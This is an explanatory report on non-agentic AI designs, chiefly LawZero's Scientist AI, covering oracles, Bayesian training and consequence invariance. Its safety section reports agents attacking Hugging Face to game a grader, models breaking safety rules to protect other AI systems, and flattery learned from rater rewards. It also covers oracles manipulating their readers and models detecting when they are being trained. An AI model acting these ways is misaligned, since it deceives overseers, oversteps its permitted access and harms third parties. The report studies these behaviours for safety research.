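# Performance limits of non-agentic AI systems trained without human annotation

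## What is a non-agentic AI system, and what counts as human annotation?

A non-agentic AI system returns predictions or answers, has no goals of its own, and has almost no means of acting on the world. Researchers have long discussed such systems as "oracles". The idea has become more urgent as companies turn language models into agents, programs that browse the web, write and run software, and make purchases with little supervision. Scientist AI, the proposal that comes up most often below, is a system that would estimate how probable statements about the world are. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed it with LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit whose research he directs.

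How capable a non-agentic AI system could become depends partly on what it learns from. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), today's most powerful systems learn first by imitating vast amounts of human text, and then from rewards for answers that users approve. Those approvals are one kind of human annotation, and some researchers want to train systems without human annotation. Both "non-agentic" and "without human annotation" need defining, because neither is as clear-cut as it sounds.

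### Agency as a matter of degree

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of "agent". The loosest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which would include a thermostat.

LawZero's definition is more demanding. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines agency by three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes and favour behaviour that leads to them. Intelligence is the capacity to acquire and use knowledge, which includes learning, memory and reasoning. A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three.

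| System | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing scale | Displays a weight | None | Next to none |
| Chess engine | Picks moves on a board | Clear but narrow: it ranks winning above losing | High at chess, none elsewhere |
| Base model (a language model straight after its first stage of training) | Returns probabilities for the next piece of text | None as a predictor, though its users can add some | Broad |
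| Coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code | Edits files, runs commands | Pursues the user's task over many steps | Broad |

The base model is hard to classify. Fornasiere and colleagues call a system goal-directed when it breaks a symmetry between outcomes, preferring one to another with all else equal. A model that merely matches the statistics of human text does not do that. But humans are agents, and their text is full of plans. Suppose a programmer gives a base model a page that states a goal and lists the steps taken so far, runs whatever command the model writes next, adds the result to the page, and repeats. The model's continuations will now look like the work of somebody pursuing the goal, although nothing inside the network has changed. The ordinary program code around the model, here the loop, is called a scaffold. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* calls this sort of agency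 explicit, since anyone can read the loop, and reserves "implicit agency" for drives inside a network that no designer specified. "Non-agentic" therefore has to describe a whole system, scaffold included, because a network that is non-agentic in one system may be part of an agentic one elsewhere.

Other researchers define agency differently. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) treats it as independent of intelligence and measures it by how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how long its goals persist. By that measure, an unintelligent program that persistently pursues one aim is highly agentic, while LawZero would score it low. This disagreement seems to be mostly about words. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel raise a more substantial point. They grade systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. On efficacy (the power to affect an environment,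 from 0 to 5), they give the Go program AlphaGo a 1 and the original ChatGPT-3.5, without tools, a 2. AlphaGo can change only a game, whereas ChatGPT-3.5 can have effects through the people who read its answers. So a system that only answers questions still has affordances, and they grow with the number of people who act on its answers.

LawZero's version of non-agentic AI usefully separates intelligence from affordances and goal-directedness. Its designers aim for high intelligence with few affordances and almost no goal-directedness. Whether intelligence can keep rising under those conditions is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how the system learns.

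### How these systems learn

Pretraining is the first stage of training for nearly every large language model, and it produces the base model. The model is given text from an enormous collection and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the one that actually came next slightly more probable. Nobody has to label anything, because the correct answer is already in the text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

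The usual penalty in pretraining is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what occurred. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. If the model gave the true next word a probability of 1/2, the loss is 1 bit. At 1/4 it is 2 bits, and at 1/1000 it is about 10.

The virtue of log loss is that it rewards honest probabilities. Take a forecaster who knows only the month, in a month when it rains on 30% of days. If the forecast is always $q$, the average loss per day is

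$$L(q) = -0.3\log_2 q - 0.7\log_2(1-q).$$

A forecast of 0.3 gives an average loss of 0.88 bits a day, the lowest of any forecast. Raising the forecast to 0.5 increases the loss to 1.00 bits, and lowering it to 0.1 increases the loss to 1.10 bits. The remaining 0.88 bits are the uncertainty about the day's weather when the forecaster knows only the month, and a barometer would reduce it.

This also makes goal-directedness more concrete. Fornasiere and colleagues contrast a classifier trained with plain log loss, which they regard as free of preferences, with one whose designers doubled the weight on one class. In the example, doubling the penalty on rainy days moves the best forecast from 0.3 to 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46, even though the chance of rain is still 0.3.

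In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two main forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score reflects what people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it reflects correctness on tasks such as mathematics or programming, where software can often check the answers. Developers generally apply these methods after pretraining. They can greatly improve performance but are also a suspected source of unwanted goals, so Scientist AI's designers rule out rewarding a predictor for the effects of its answers.

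Their target is the Bayesian posterior: the probabilities that follow from a starting belief, the prior, after updating on the data. Each theory gets a weight proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gave to the data. Suppose a coin is either fair (prior 0.9) or two-headed (prior 0.1), and three tosses all come up heads. The fair coin had a 1/8 chance of doing that and the two-headed coin was certain to, so the weights are 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.1125 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Rescaled to add up to one, they give 0.53 for fair and 0.47 for two-headed. The probability of heads on the next toss averages over both theories:

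$$0.53 \times 0.5 + 0.47 \times 1 \approx 0.74.$$

Someone who picks the theory that best fits the data will be certain of heads, while someone who picks the theory with the larger posterior weight will give heads a 50% chance. Averaging the theories' predictions avoids committing to either theory, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, value it for this protection against overconfidence. Their prior favours short theories by halving a theory's starting probability for each additional bit needed to write it down, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival begins about a thousand times less likely.

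The sum can be done by hand for two theories, but not for every theory about the world, where a neural network can only approximate the result. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sources of error. The posterior itself may mislead because the data are thin or the prior is bad, or the network may approximate the posterior poorly because it has too little computing power. In the coin example, 0.74 is already the exact answer given three tosses, so more computing will not improve it, but a fourth toss will.

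### Four sources of training signal

The information that steers training comes from four places:

- labels, ratings and model answers that people produce in order to train a system, such as a radiologist's outlines of tumours or a contractor's choice between two chatbot replies;
- text that people wrote for other reasons, from novels and forum threads to research papers and software;
- physical measurements, such as thermometer readings and telescope images;
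- results that a program computes, such as who won a game, whether a piece of code runs correctly, or whether a formal proof is valid.

Only the labels, ratings and model answers are human annotation. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* makes a different distinction, based on what a system may take as true. It treats direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematical results as facts in the training data, and everything else as a record that somebody said something. Whether something counts as human annotation depends instead on who did the work and why.

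The same words can therefore be either ordinary text or annotation. A physics textbook with solutions at the back is ordinary human text, but the same solutions would be annotation if an AI company had commissioned them. The distinction is a bit arbitrary, but it reflects a practical difference. Existing text costs relatively little per page to collect, whereas each new task needs new annotation from someone competent to judge the answers, and such people become scarcer as the tasks get harder.

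Some cases are harder to classify. Verifiable rewards need no annotator when a proof checker verifies the output, but they do when the system compares an answer with a key that someone wrote for the training run. In distillation, developers train a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher. If human ratings shaped the teacher, they also influence the student indirectly, so the student is arguably not annotation-free even if no one rated its outputs.

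A system can be free of annotation and still depend on people almost everywhere. AlphaGo, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe it, learned from professional games as well as from play against itself. The professionals were trying to win, not to train a computer, so their moves were not annotation, but the program's early training drew directly on their skill. Language models depend on people far more heavily. Human authors wrote most of the text, and data workers collect, clean and filter it, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as potentially labour-intensive. If those workers tag examples as good or bad to train a filter, the tags are annotation, though they train the filter and affect the language model only indirectly. Even measurements and programs depend on people to decide where to put a thermometer or to write the tests.

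Scientist AI might depend on human annotation, because it needs a preparatory step that sorts raw sources into facts and claims, and this sorting might require many hand-labelled examples. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe what the step must achieve but don't supply a finished algorithm.

### Superhuman, and limited by what?

"Superhuman" can mean better than a typical expert, better than the best expert, or better than a group of experts who pool what they know. These standards differ widely. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems by performance. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th, and a "virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms every human.

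In practice researchers compare a system with whichever people they managed to recruit. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task and takes the best attempt as its expert baseline. This baseline gets harder to beat as more experts attempt the task. If a system is exactly as good as the experts and luck decides each contest, it will beat a single expert half the time, the best of two a third of the time, and the best of ten one time in eleven. The baseline also depends on the conditions the experts work under. In *TasteVal* each expert was paid for 4 to 16 hours of reading beforehand, worked under the same time and computing budgets as the other experts on the task, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

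Pooled forecasts set an even higher standard. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that recent studies define "superforecaster-level" by the combined predictions of expert forecasters, though the term originally referred to exceptional individuals. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) goes further and reserves "superintelligence" for systems that, among other things, beat expert ensembles across every family of tasks tested. Log loss shows why groups are hard to beat. Suppose two events both happen. One forecaster gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and the other gave 0.3 and 0.9. Each forecaster has a total log loss of 1.89 bits. Averaging their forecasts gives 0.6 for both events and lowers the total to 1.47 bits.

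The word "superhuman" is best kept for beating the best individual experts at a stated task, under stated conditions. Without a stated task, the claim is ambiguous. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, for example, count mastery of 200 languages among the superhuman abilities that AI already has. No person can match that range, but a good native writer may still be better than the AI in any one of those languages.

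A ceiling is a level of performance that adding more of some resource cannot raise, and a claim about a ceiling is incomplete unless it states what stays fixed. The forecaster's 0.88 bits is the lowest possible loss, and so a ceiling on performance, only for someone who knows nothing but the month. For the coin, 0.74 is the best available answer only while there are three tosses to go on. Claims about language models often don't state what is fixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much recent progress to techniques applied after pretraining and to extra computing at the time of use, so a model's score when it answers immediately is not a ceiling on what it can do with an hour to work.

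Six things might cap a non-agentic system that learns without annotation:

1. If a system learns mainly from what people have written, can it become better than the people who wrote it?
2. How good can prediction get when the supply of text and measurements is finite?
3. How close can a finite amount of computing come to the best possible answer, and can more computing make up for missing data or labels?
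4. Can a system that never runs an experiment find out anything new?
5. If a model knows something that people do not, how can anyone get a true answer out of it without people to mark the answers?
6. How much ability disappears along with goals and the power to act?

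## What non-agentic designs have been proposed, and how would they work?

Most proposals for non-agentic AI are older than today's large language models, and some don't specify a training method. Each proposal accepts some limitations in exchange for safety, and Scientist AI has several of the same limitations.

### Oracles and tools

An oracle is a system whose only action is to answer questions. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom ask how the owners of a machine that is already at least as intelligent as a person, however it was built, could confine it to answering questions. Their options include physically isolating the machine, controlling what it can learn about the outside world, and trying to shape its motivation. They conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous, partly because it could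 manipulate the people who read its answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that earlier work tried to contain a finished superintelligence, whereas they want to train the system while it is confined, so that it is unlikely to develop preferences.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), with Google Maps as his model. An agent works out which action would best achieve some aim and then takes it. A tool does the same calculation, so it can plan as well as an agent, but it displays the result, along with alternatives and likely consequences, and leaves the decision to the user.

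Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that Karnofsky was criticising, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that Google Maps works because its designers know exactly what makes a route good and drivers can check a route at a glance. But plans for curing a disease are too numerous to display, and each has too many consequences to list, so the program needs a criterion for what to show. If the criterion misses something people care about, the top-ranked plan may be harmful in a way the summary leaves out. This is a good objection to a system that searches through plans. It has less force against a system that only estimates the probability of a given statement, since the user does the searching, but such a system can only assess statements the user thinks of.

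Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke's *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) deals with what happens when an oracle's answers affect its own score. Suppose an oracle is rewarded for low log loss, and somebody asks it whether a bank will fail this month. If nobody reads the forecast, the chance of failure is 10%, and the best forecast, 0.1, has an expected loss of 0.47 bits. But a published forecast of 0.99 would start a run on the bank and make failure 99% likely. Its expected loss would be only 0.08 bits, so the oracle would get a better score for the forecast that causes the run.

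Their counterfactual oracle removes this incentive. Before anybody sees an answer, a random device determines whether it is erased. If it is, an automatic process later compares the erased answer with what happened and sets the reward. If it isn't, people read the answer and the reward is always zero. An answer can therefore affect the reward only when nobody reads it, and in that case the best forecast for the bank is 10%. Since the reward comes from a measured outcome, the design needs no human annotation. However, it suits only questions that an automatic process can settle later, and its answers describe a world in which nobody read them, so the 10% forecast would be too low if publishing it frightened some depositors.

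The low-bandwidth oracle can answer questions even when people reading the answer changes the outcome. People write a fixed list of possible answers, the oracle picks one, and its reward depends on how well that choice turns out once people have used it. Picking one of 1,000 options conveys at most about 10 bits, which is too little for a persuasive message. The oracle can only give the right answer if somebody has thought of it and put it on the list.

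### Microscopes and services

Microscope AI was proposed by Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. As Evan Hubinger describes it in *An Overview of 11 Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020), researchers would train a model purely to predict some body of data, but never use its predictions. Instead, they would inspect the network's internals to find out what it has learned about the data, and use that knowledge to make their own decisions. The network might be superhuman at prediction, but its users would gain only the knowledge that the inspection tools can reveal and people can understand.

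Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes the least restrictive proposal, "comprehensive AI services," a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services develop new ones, so the collection can learn to do almost anything even though no single system has broad, lasting aims. Drexler allows agents among the services, provided that their tasks are bounded, and he does not restrict how developers train them. His proposal therefore gives little indication of what a system can learn without goals or without annotation.

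| Proposal | What trains it | Where its ability comes from | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed oracle | Left open | A general intelligence built by any method | Every action except answering |
| Tool AI | Left open | The same planning that an agent would do | Carrying out its plans |
| Counterfactual oracle | Scores against measured outcomes, for erased answers only | Any method that can learn from such scores | Questions that no automatic process can settle, and the effects of being read |
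| Low-bandwidth oracle | Scores for how its chosen answers turn out | Any method that can learn from such scores | Every answer that is not on the list |
| Microscope AI | Prediction of a body of data | Patterns in the data, which people then study | Direct use of its predictions |
| AI services | Whatever suits each task | Many bounded systems, some of which build others | A single system with broad, lasting aims |

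Scientist AI learns by predicting a fixed body of data, as microscope AI does, and then answers people's questions, as an oracle does.

### The 2025 design: generate theories and average over them

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues divided the first version of Scientist AI into two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data. An inference machine then answers questions by working out what each theory implies and averaging the results, as in the coin example, where the fair and two-headed theories together gave a 74% chance of heads. The theories are causal, so the system can estimate whether a drug would lower a patient's blood pressure, not only whether people who take the drug tend to have lower blood pressure.

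Averaging over theories is difficult because there are too many of them. Even if each theory is only a diagram whose arrows show which of five variables directly influence which others, there are 29,281 possible diagrams without loops. With eleven variables, there are about 3 × 10²². A theory of chemistry would be far longer than any of these diagrams.

To get around this, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use training objectives in the style of generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021. A GFlowNet builds an object piece by piece, such as by adding one arrow at a time to a diagram. Training adjusts the network until its chance of producing an object is proportional to that object's score. If the score is a theory's prior probability times the probability of the data under that theory, the network's chance of generating a theory equals the theory's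 posterior probability.

In the simplest case, where there is only one way to build each theory, the training penalty for a theory $\theta$ is

$$\left(\log \frac{Z \, P(\theta)}{w(\theta)}\right)^2,$$

where $w(\theta)$ is the theory's score, $P(\theta)$ is the network's chance of generating it, and $Z$ is one more number that the network learns. The penalty can be zero for every theory only if $Z$ equals the sum of all the scores and $P(\theta)$ equals the posterior. For the coin, the scores were 0.1125 for "fair" and 0.1 for "two-headed", so $Z$ should settle at 0.2125 and the network should generate "fair" 53% of the time. Reinforcement learning that simply maximised the same scores would settle on "fair" every time, because that theory scores highest.

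Training handles one theory at a time, which avoids adding up 10²² scores, but the penalty corrects the network only on the theories it generates. If the best explanation is long and unusual, the network may never generate it, and the average over the theories it does generate can be badly wrong while the measured penalty stays small.

Tristan Deleu and colleagues used a GFlowNet to generate causal diagrams in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (2022). For diagrams with five variables, they could check its output against the exact posterior. This check is impossible for large theories. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues concede that researchers had tried their inference methods only on short theories and small networks.

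### The 2026 design: from web page to record

In the version that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published in July 2026, the system no longer has to write out complete theories. They still define the right answer as an average over causal theories, each a computer program, but a neural network called the Predictor now estimates that average directly. A second model, the Explainer, generates a few relevant statements for each question. (Fornasiere and colleagues call these the estimator and the generator in their overview of the design.) The system has three stages. Contextualization rewrites the training data, the Predictor and Explainer are trained on the result, and a scaffold selects which answers to release.

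For example, a Flat Earth Society web page might state that the Earth is flat. A base model trained on this page would learn how such text continues. Contextualization replaces the page with a true record that the Society made this false statement, together with the place and date of publication.

Measurements, program outputs and proven results enter the data as factual observations. Everything else enters as "communication acts", which record that someone said something, and the wording distinguishes the two types. This also handles text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", because "Yoshua uttered Hello!" can be a factual statement.

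The boundary between verified facts and communication acts is unclear for established science. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, and LawZero's plain-language account gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Neither is a single measurement, a program's output or a mathematical proof. Elsewhere, the paper counts communicated scientific theories as communication acts, which lets the system treat the current consensus as uncertain. Someone therefore has to decide how much established science to enter as fact. Entering more gives the Predictor more to build on, but it has to treat any mistake entered this way as true.

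Bengio, Richardson and colleagues expect contextualization to make occasional errors and suggest checks on data quality. They have yet to supply the algorithm, which matters because it has to process roughly the same body of text that a language model learns from. For each passage, it has to identify who is speaking, whether they are making a claim and, if so, what the claim is. This is already hard for a news report that quotes a spokesman summarising a study.

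### Why "X is true" must be among the explanations

A predictor that learned only from communication acts could become very good at forecasting who says what without estimating who is right. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues address this with latent statements, which are statements whose truth nobody has observed but which would help explain observations. The Explainer can generate any latent statements, but it must include "X is true" whenever a record shows that an author asserted X.

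The rule forces the Predictor to split its explanation of the record into two cases:

$$P(\text{A wrote X}) = P(\text{A wrote X} \mid \text{X is true})\,P(\text{X is true}) + P(\text{A wrote X} \mid \text{X is false})\,P(\text{X is false}).$$

To use this equation, the Predictor must assign a probability to "X is true" and estimate how much the author's words depend on whether X is true. Training then adjusts these numbers to fit all the records together. Every record about ships, satellites, time zones and eclipses therefore has some bearing on the probability the Predictor assigns to "the Earth is flat".

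An example with invented numbers shows how evidence affects the claim that the Earth is flat. The example starts with even odds, which are generous to the claim. The Flat Earth Society would almost certainly publish its claim either way, with a probability of, say, 0.99 if the Earth is flat and 0.98 if it is round, so its web page multiplies the odds on a flat Earth by only 1.01. A short logged flight time from Santiago to Sydney is much stronger evidence, because the two cities lie very far apart on the usual flat-Earth map. If such a short flight has a probability of 0.5 on a round Earth and 0.0005 on a flat one, the log divides the odds by 1,000. Three independent measurements of that strength divide them by a billion, which leaves a posterior probability of about one in a billion.

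Fornasiere and colleagues imagine a harder test, in which someone floods the internet with pages saying that the Earth is flat. They argue that the system would only learn more about the people who wrote the pages. Whether it does depends on how it explains the copies. If it treats a thousand pages as independent evidence, each with the factor of 1.01 used above, together they multiply the odds by more than 20,000. If instead the Explainer generates the statement "these pages copy the Society's text" and the Predictor assigns it a high probability, the pages barely change the odds, because a copy would have the same wording whatever the shape of the Earth.

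Measurements would outweigh a flood of claims that the Earth is flat. But on a question with few measurements, such as who started a war or whether a company's product works, the system would depend much more on recognising which sources are independent. Recording the source and date of each claim helps with this. A flood of claims designed to look independent would be harder to recognise, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues exclude deliberately manipulated data from their analysis.

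Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also rely on two assumptions about latent statements. The first is that facts about the world will usually explain the data better than facts about what people say. A single statement, such as "this compound is toxic", can account for warnings, accident reports and laboratory results in many languages, whereas a theory that refers only to what people say has to explain each separately. The second is that "X is true" will keep its ordinary meaning inside the system and not drift into something like "most experts would agree with X". They expect the meaning to stay stable because the same words appear in the latent statement and in people's claims. They treat both assumptions as premises to test experimentally, for example by asking the Predictor the same question in factual form and in "somebody said" form, or in paraphrase and translation.

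### How the Predictor answers

The Predictor takes a context and a statement, and returns the probability that the statement is true given the context. In LawZero's example, the statement is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the answer is 0.05. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions.

It can answer in two ways. In the fast way, the network simply returns a number. In the slow way, the Explainer generates several small sets of latent statements, the Predictor judges whether the statements in each set are true and what would follow for the question, and the system averages the results:

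$$Q(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q(y \mid x, z_k).$$

Here $x$ is the context, $y$ is the statement in question, and $z_k$ is the $k$-th set of latent statements with their sampled truth values.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues use an example from mathematics to illustrate why the slower method, generating an explanation before answering, helps. Suppose the Predictor, asked directly whether a conjecture is true, gives it a probability of 0.3. The Explainer then generates a sketch of a proof. If the Predictor gives the sketch a 0.9 probability of being sound, and the conjecture would still have a probability of 0.3 if the sketch failed, then the conjecture's overall probability is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93. The sketch improved a poor first approximation, though nothing about the world had changed. The system can also return the sketch with the number, so that a reader can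 see where the number came from.

The Explainer's output resembles the reasoning text that current language models write before they answer, except that the Predictor separately determines how much each step counts. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore do not require the Explainer to be as neutral as the Predictor, since a misleading argument has little effect on the answer if the Predictor gives it a low probability. Performance still depends on both parts. If the Explainer never generates the right proof, the answer stays near 0.3 however good the Predictor is at checking proofs. The 2025 design had the same weakness, but in the 2026 design the Predictor can at least use its direct estimate.

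Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that this system would in principle contain as much knowledge as an ordinary language model, since contextualization adds information about sources and removes nothing. A user could recover a language model's predictions by asking for the probability that the text continues with each possible next word. They call this an engineering requirement and have not tested it.

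LawZero does not want to build the Predictor from an existing language model, because such a model has already learned to imitate people. The network has to start from random values, which makes training more expensive because LawZero cannot reuse the knowledge from pretraining that others have already paid for. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues suggest a cheaper experiment, in which researchers continue training an existing language model with contextualized data and the new objective. The resulting model would not be a true Scientist AI, but it could provide early evidence on whether the method improves accuracy.

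The training objective is also unfinished. In the paper's design, the training penalty must be zero only when every answer matches the Bayesian posterior, and answers must not be rewarded for their effects on the world (consequence invariance). Many penalties could meet the first requirement in principle, but it is hard to find one that can be computed without already knowing the posterior. The GFlowNet penalty can be computed this way for small theories.

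### How the scaffold releases or withholds an answer

The Predictor always produces a number, but the user does not always see it. The scaffold must first allow for the possibility that publishing the answer will change the outcome. Borrowing from Armstrong and O'Rorke's oracles, Fornasiere and colleagues would have the estimator answer questions of the form "how probable is this event if the published answer is $q$?" for various values of $q$. The scaffold then looks for a value that would still be correct once published.

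The bank example may have two consistent values, 0.1 and 0.99, if publishing 0.1 leaves the chance of failure at 10% and publishing 0.99 raises it to 99%. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues let the scaffold choose between them by an explicit rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the value with the lower risk of harm. If no value is consistent, the scaffold can choose the one that comes closest. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this design gives forecasts for the world in which people read them. But it depends on accurate answers about the effects of publication, and Fornasiere and colleagues call getting those answers an open problem.

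The scaffold also checks whether the answer is dangerous. It has the Predictor estimate the probability of some harmful event, which the designers have specified, both if the scaffold releases the answer and if it withholds it. It then compares the two in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_{\text{release}}}{1-p_{\text{release}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{withhold}}}{1-p_{\text{withhold}}}.$$

If $\Delta$ reaches a chosen threshold, the user receives the symbol "noprediction" instead of a number. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance of success and a 30% chance that releasing this figure leads to harm. If the chance of harm without release were 1%, $\Delta$ would be about 3.75, so releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by more than 40.

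Because the rule compares odds, an answer that raises a risk from one in a million to two in a million has nearly the same $\Delta$ as one that raises it from 1% to 2%. A strict threshold could therefore block many harmless answers, especially if the Predictor's estimates of very small risks are unreliable. The rule also depends on the assumption that withholding an answer is safe. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold needs a separate analysis when silence is itself risky, as it might be for a doctor in an emergency.

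For a public version, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest two further restrictions, which they think may be enough. Users could ask only about facts, and they could not ask how agents would behave. The second restriction is meant to block questions such as how an expert chemist would make a drug. Read literally, it would also exclude forecasts of elections, markets and court rulings, which depend on what people do, and the public system would then be less useful than the Predictor inside it.

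### What LawZero has built so far

Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025. By December 2026, it had published a detailed description of what Scientist AI should be, but no measurements of a working system. The July 2026 paper adds many equations, which the 2025 proposal lacked, and proofs about a system that meets the paper's requirements, but it does not present a trained model. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales.

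The one experiment on LawZero's *Research* page in late November 2026 concerns existing language models. Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi, Spencer Kitts and colleagues interfered with the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models, with between 8 and 32 billion parameters each, as the models processed a particular sentence. They either blanked out some of the activity, as developers sometimes do in training, or added random noise to it. They then asked the models which sentence they had disturbed, or how. All the models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples in the prompt to tell the two kinds of interference apart. The researchers worry that a model might use such signals to detect that it is in training. The experiment provides no evidence about how well a Predictor would answer questions.

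According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that estimates the risk that another AI system's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if that risk is too high. This is a narrower test than the open-ended scientific questions in the original proposal, and the guardrail could succeed without showing that the system can outperform scientists at anything.

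LawZero's resources have grown quickly. It began with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* gives the reported initial sum as US$30 million and mentions a later grant from the Gates Foundation. The two figures are roughly the same if the first is in Canadian dollars. In July 2026 NVIDIA donated computing resources, in an amount not given in the announcement, which LawZero plans to use to train and evaluate core components at scale (LawZero, 2026).

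The largest commitment came from the governments of Canada and Germany. In February 2026 they signed a joint declaration that named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). On 16 September they announced funding of up to C$300 million, according to LawZero's press release (2026). The money will pay for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada through the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C, the technology news site BetaKit reported in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

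It is uncertain whether this C$300 million (roughly US$215 million) is enough to train a large Predictor from scratch. If renting a specialised chip costs US$2.50 an hour, the full sum would pay for about 39,000 chips for three months, with nothing left for salaries, data or failed attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of tens to hundreds of thousands of chips for pretraining today's leading models, so 39,000 is near the bottom. LawZero could probably afford to test its method at a scale large enough for the results to be informative, but could not easily afford to repeat the test many times at the scale of the largest companies.

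## Why are these designs said to be safe, and do the arguments hold?

The case for Scientist AI starts from an explanation of how today's models acquire goals that nobody gave them. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, 2026) traces these goals to both stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to reproduce text by people who were pursuing goals, so it learns those goals along with the patterns in the text. Reinforcement learning then makes any rewarded behaviour more likely, including behaviour the developers did not intend. If raters prefer agreeable answers, for example, the model learns to flatter. Staying in operation and gaining control help achieve almost any goal, so training on difficult tasks may favour them too.

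Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an incident that fits the part of the diagnosis about rewards. In mid-2026 OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity puzzles, each of which hid a secret code. The agents found a way to calculate the codes without breaking into anything. The grader checked only whether the code was correct, but the agents acted on the assumption that it would also inspect their activity records and reject codes obtained this way. About 700 agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked and make their results look legitimate.

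Lu and Bengio support the part of the argument about imitation by pointing to models that break safety rules to protect other AI systems. Protecting other systems doesn't help with the user's task, but loyalty is a common theme in human writing. However, incidents like these can't show whether the behavior came from imitation or from the other stage of training, because the models had gone through both. Bengio also presents his explanations as hypotheses.

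A common remedy is to keep the rewards but penalise the model for straying too far from its base model. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues found in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025) that this penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent when the base model is a Bayesian predictor of trusted behaviour. Scientist AI instead changes both stages. Contextualization is supposed to stop the Predictor from adopting the goals it reads about, and consequence invariance removes the rewards.

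### What consequence invariance forbids

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues require that nothing in training reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers bring about in the world. This covers effects that the developers merely predict or hope for as well as those they observe. For a Predictor that forecasts influenza, the rule would work like this:

| Forbidden | Allowed |
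|---|---|
| Rewarding the Predictor when hospitals that use its forecasts have fewer deaths | Training it to predict how many deaths would follow if a hospital published a given forecast |
| Choosing between two saved versions by how well each did after release | Choosing between them by how well each fits the fixed dataset |
| Feeding the effects of its answers back into the current training run | Recording those effects as ordinary observations for a later run |
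| Adjusting the Predictor so that its answers cause less harm | Having the scaffold withhold an answer that the Predictor expects to cause harm |

The rule forbids rewarding Predictors for good outcomes as well as for bad ones. Rewarding them for fewer deaths would favour Predictors that are good at changing what people do. An exaggerated forecast that frightened people into staying at home might then receive a higher reward than an accurate one.

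Developers can apply this rule to their own training and selection, but it is harder to apply to a market. If customers abandon forecasters whose predictions fail, the survivors may include some whose forecasts came true because people believed them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists economic competition among the ways that steering could arise without anyone training for it.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. They consider swaps of possible futures that leave the past and the prior unchanged, such as exchanging heads and tails in every future coin toss. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers swap in the same way.

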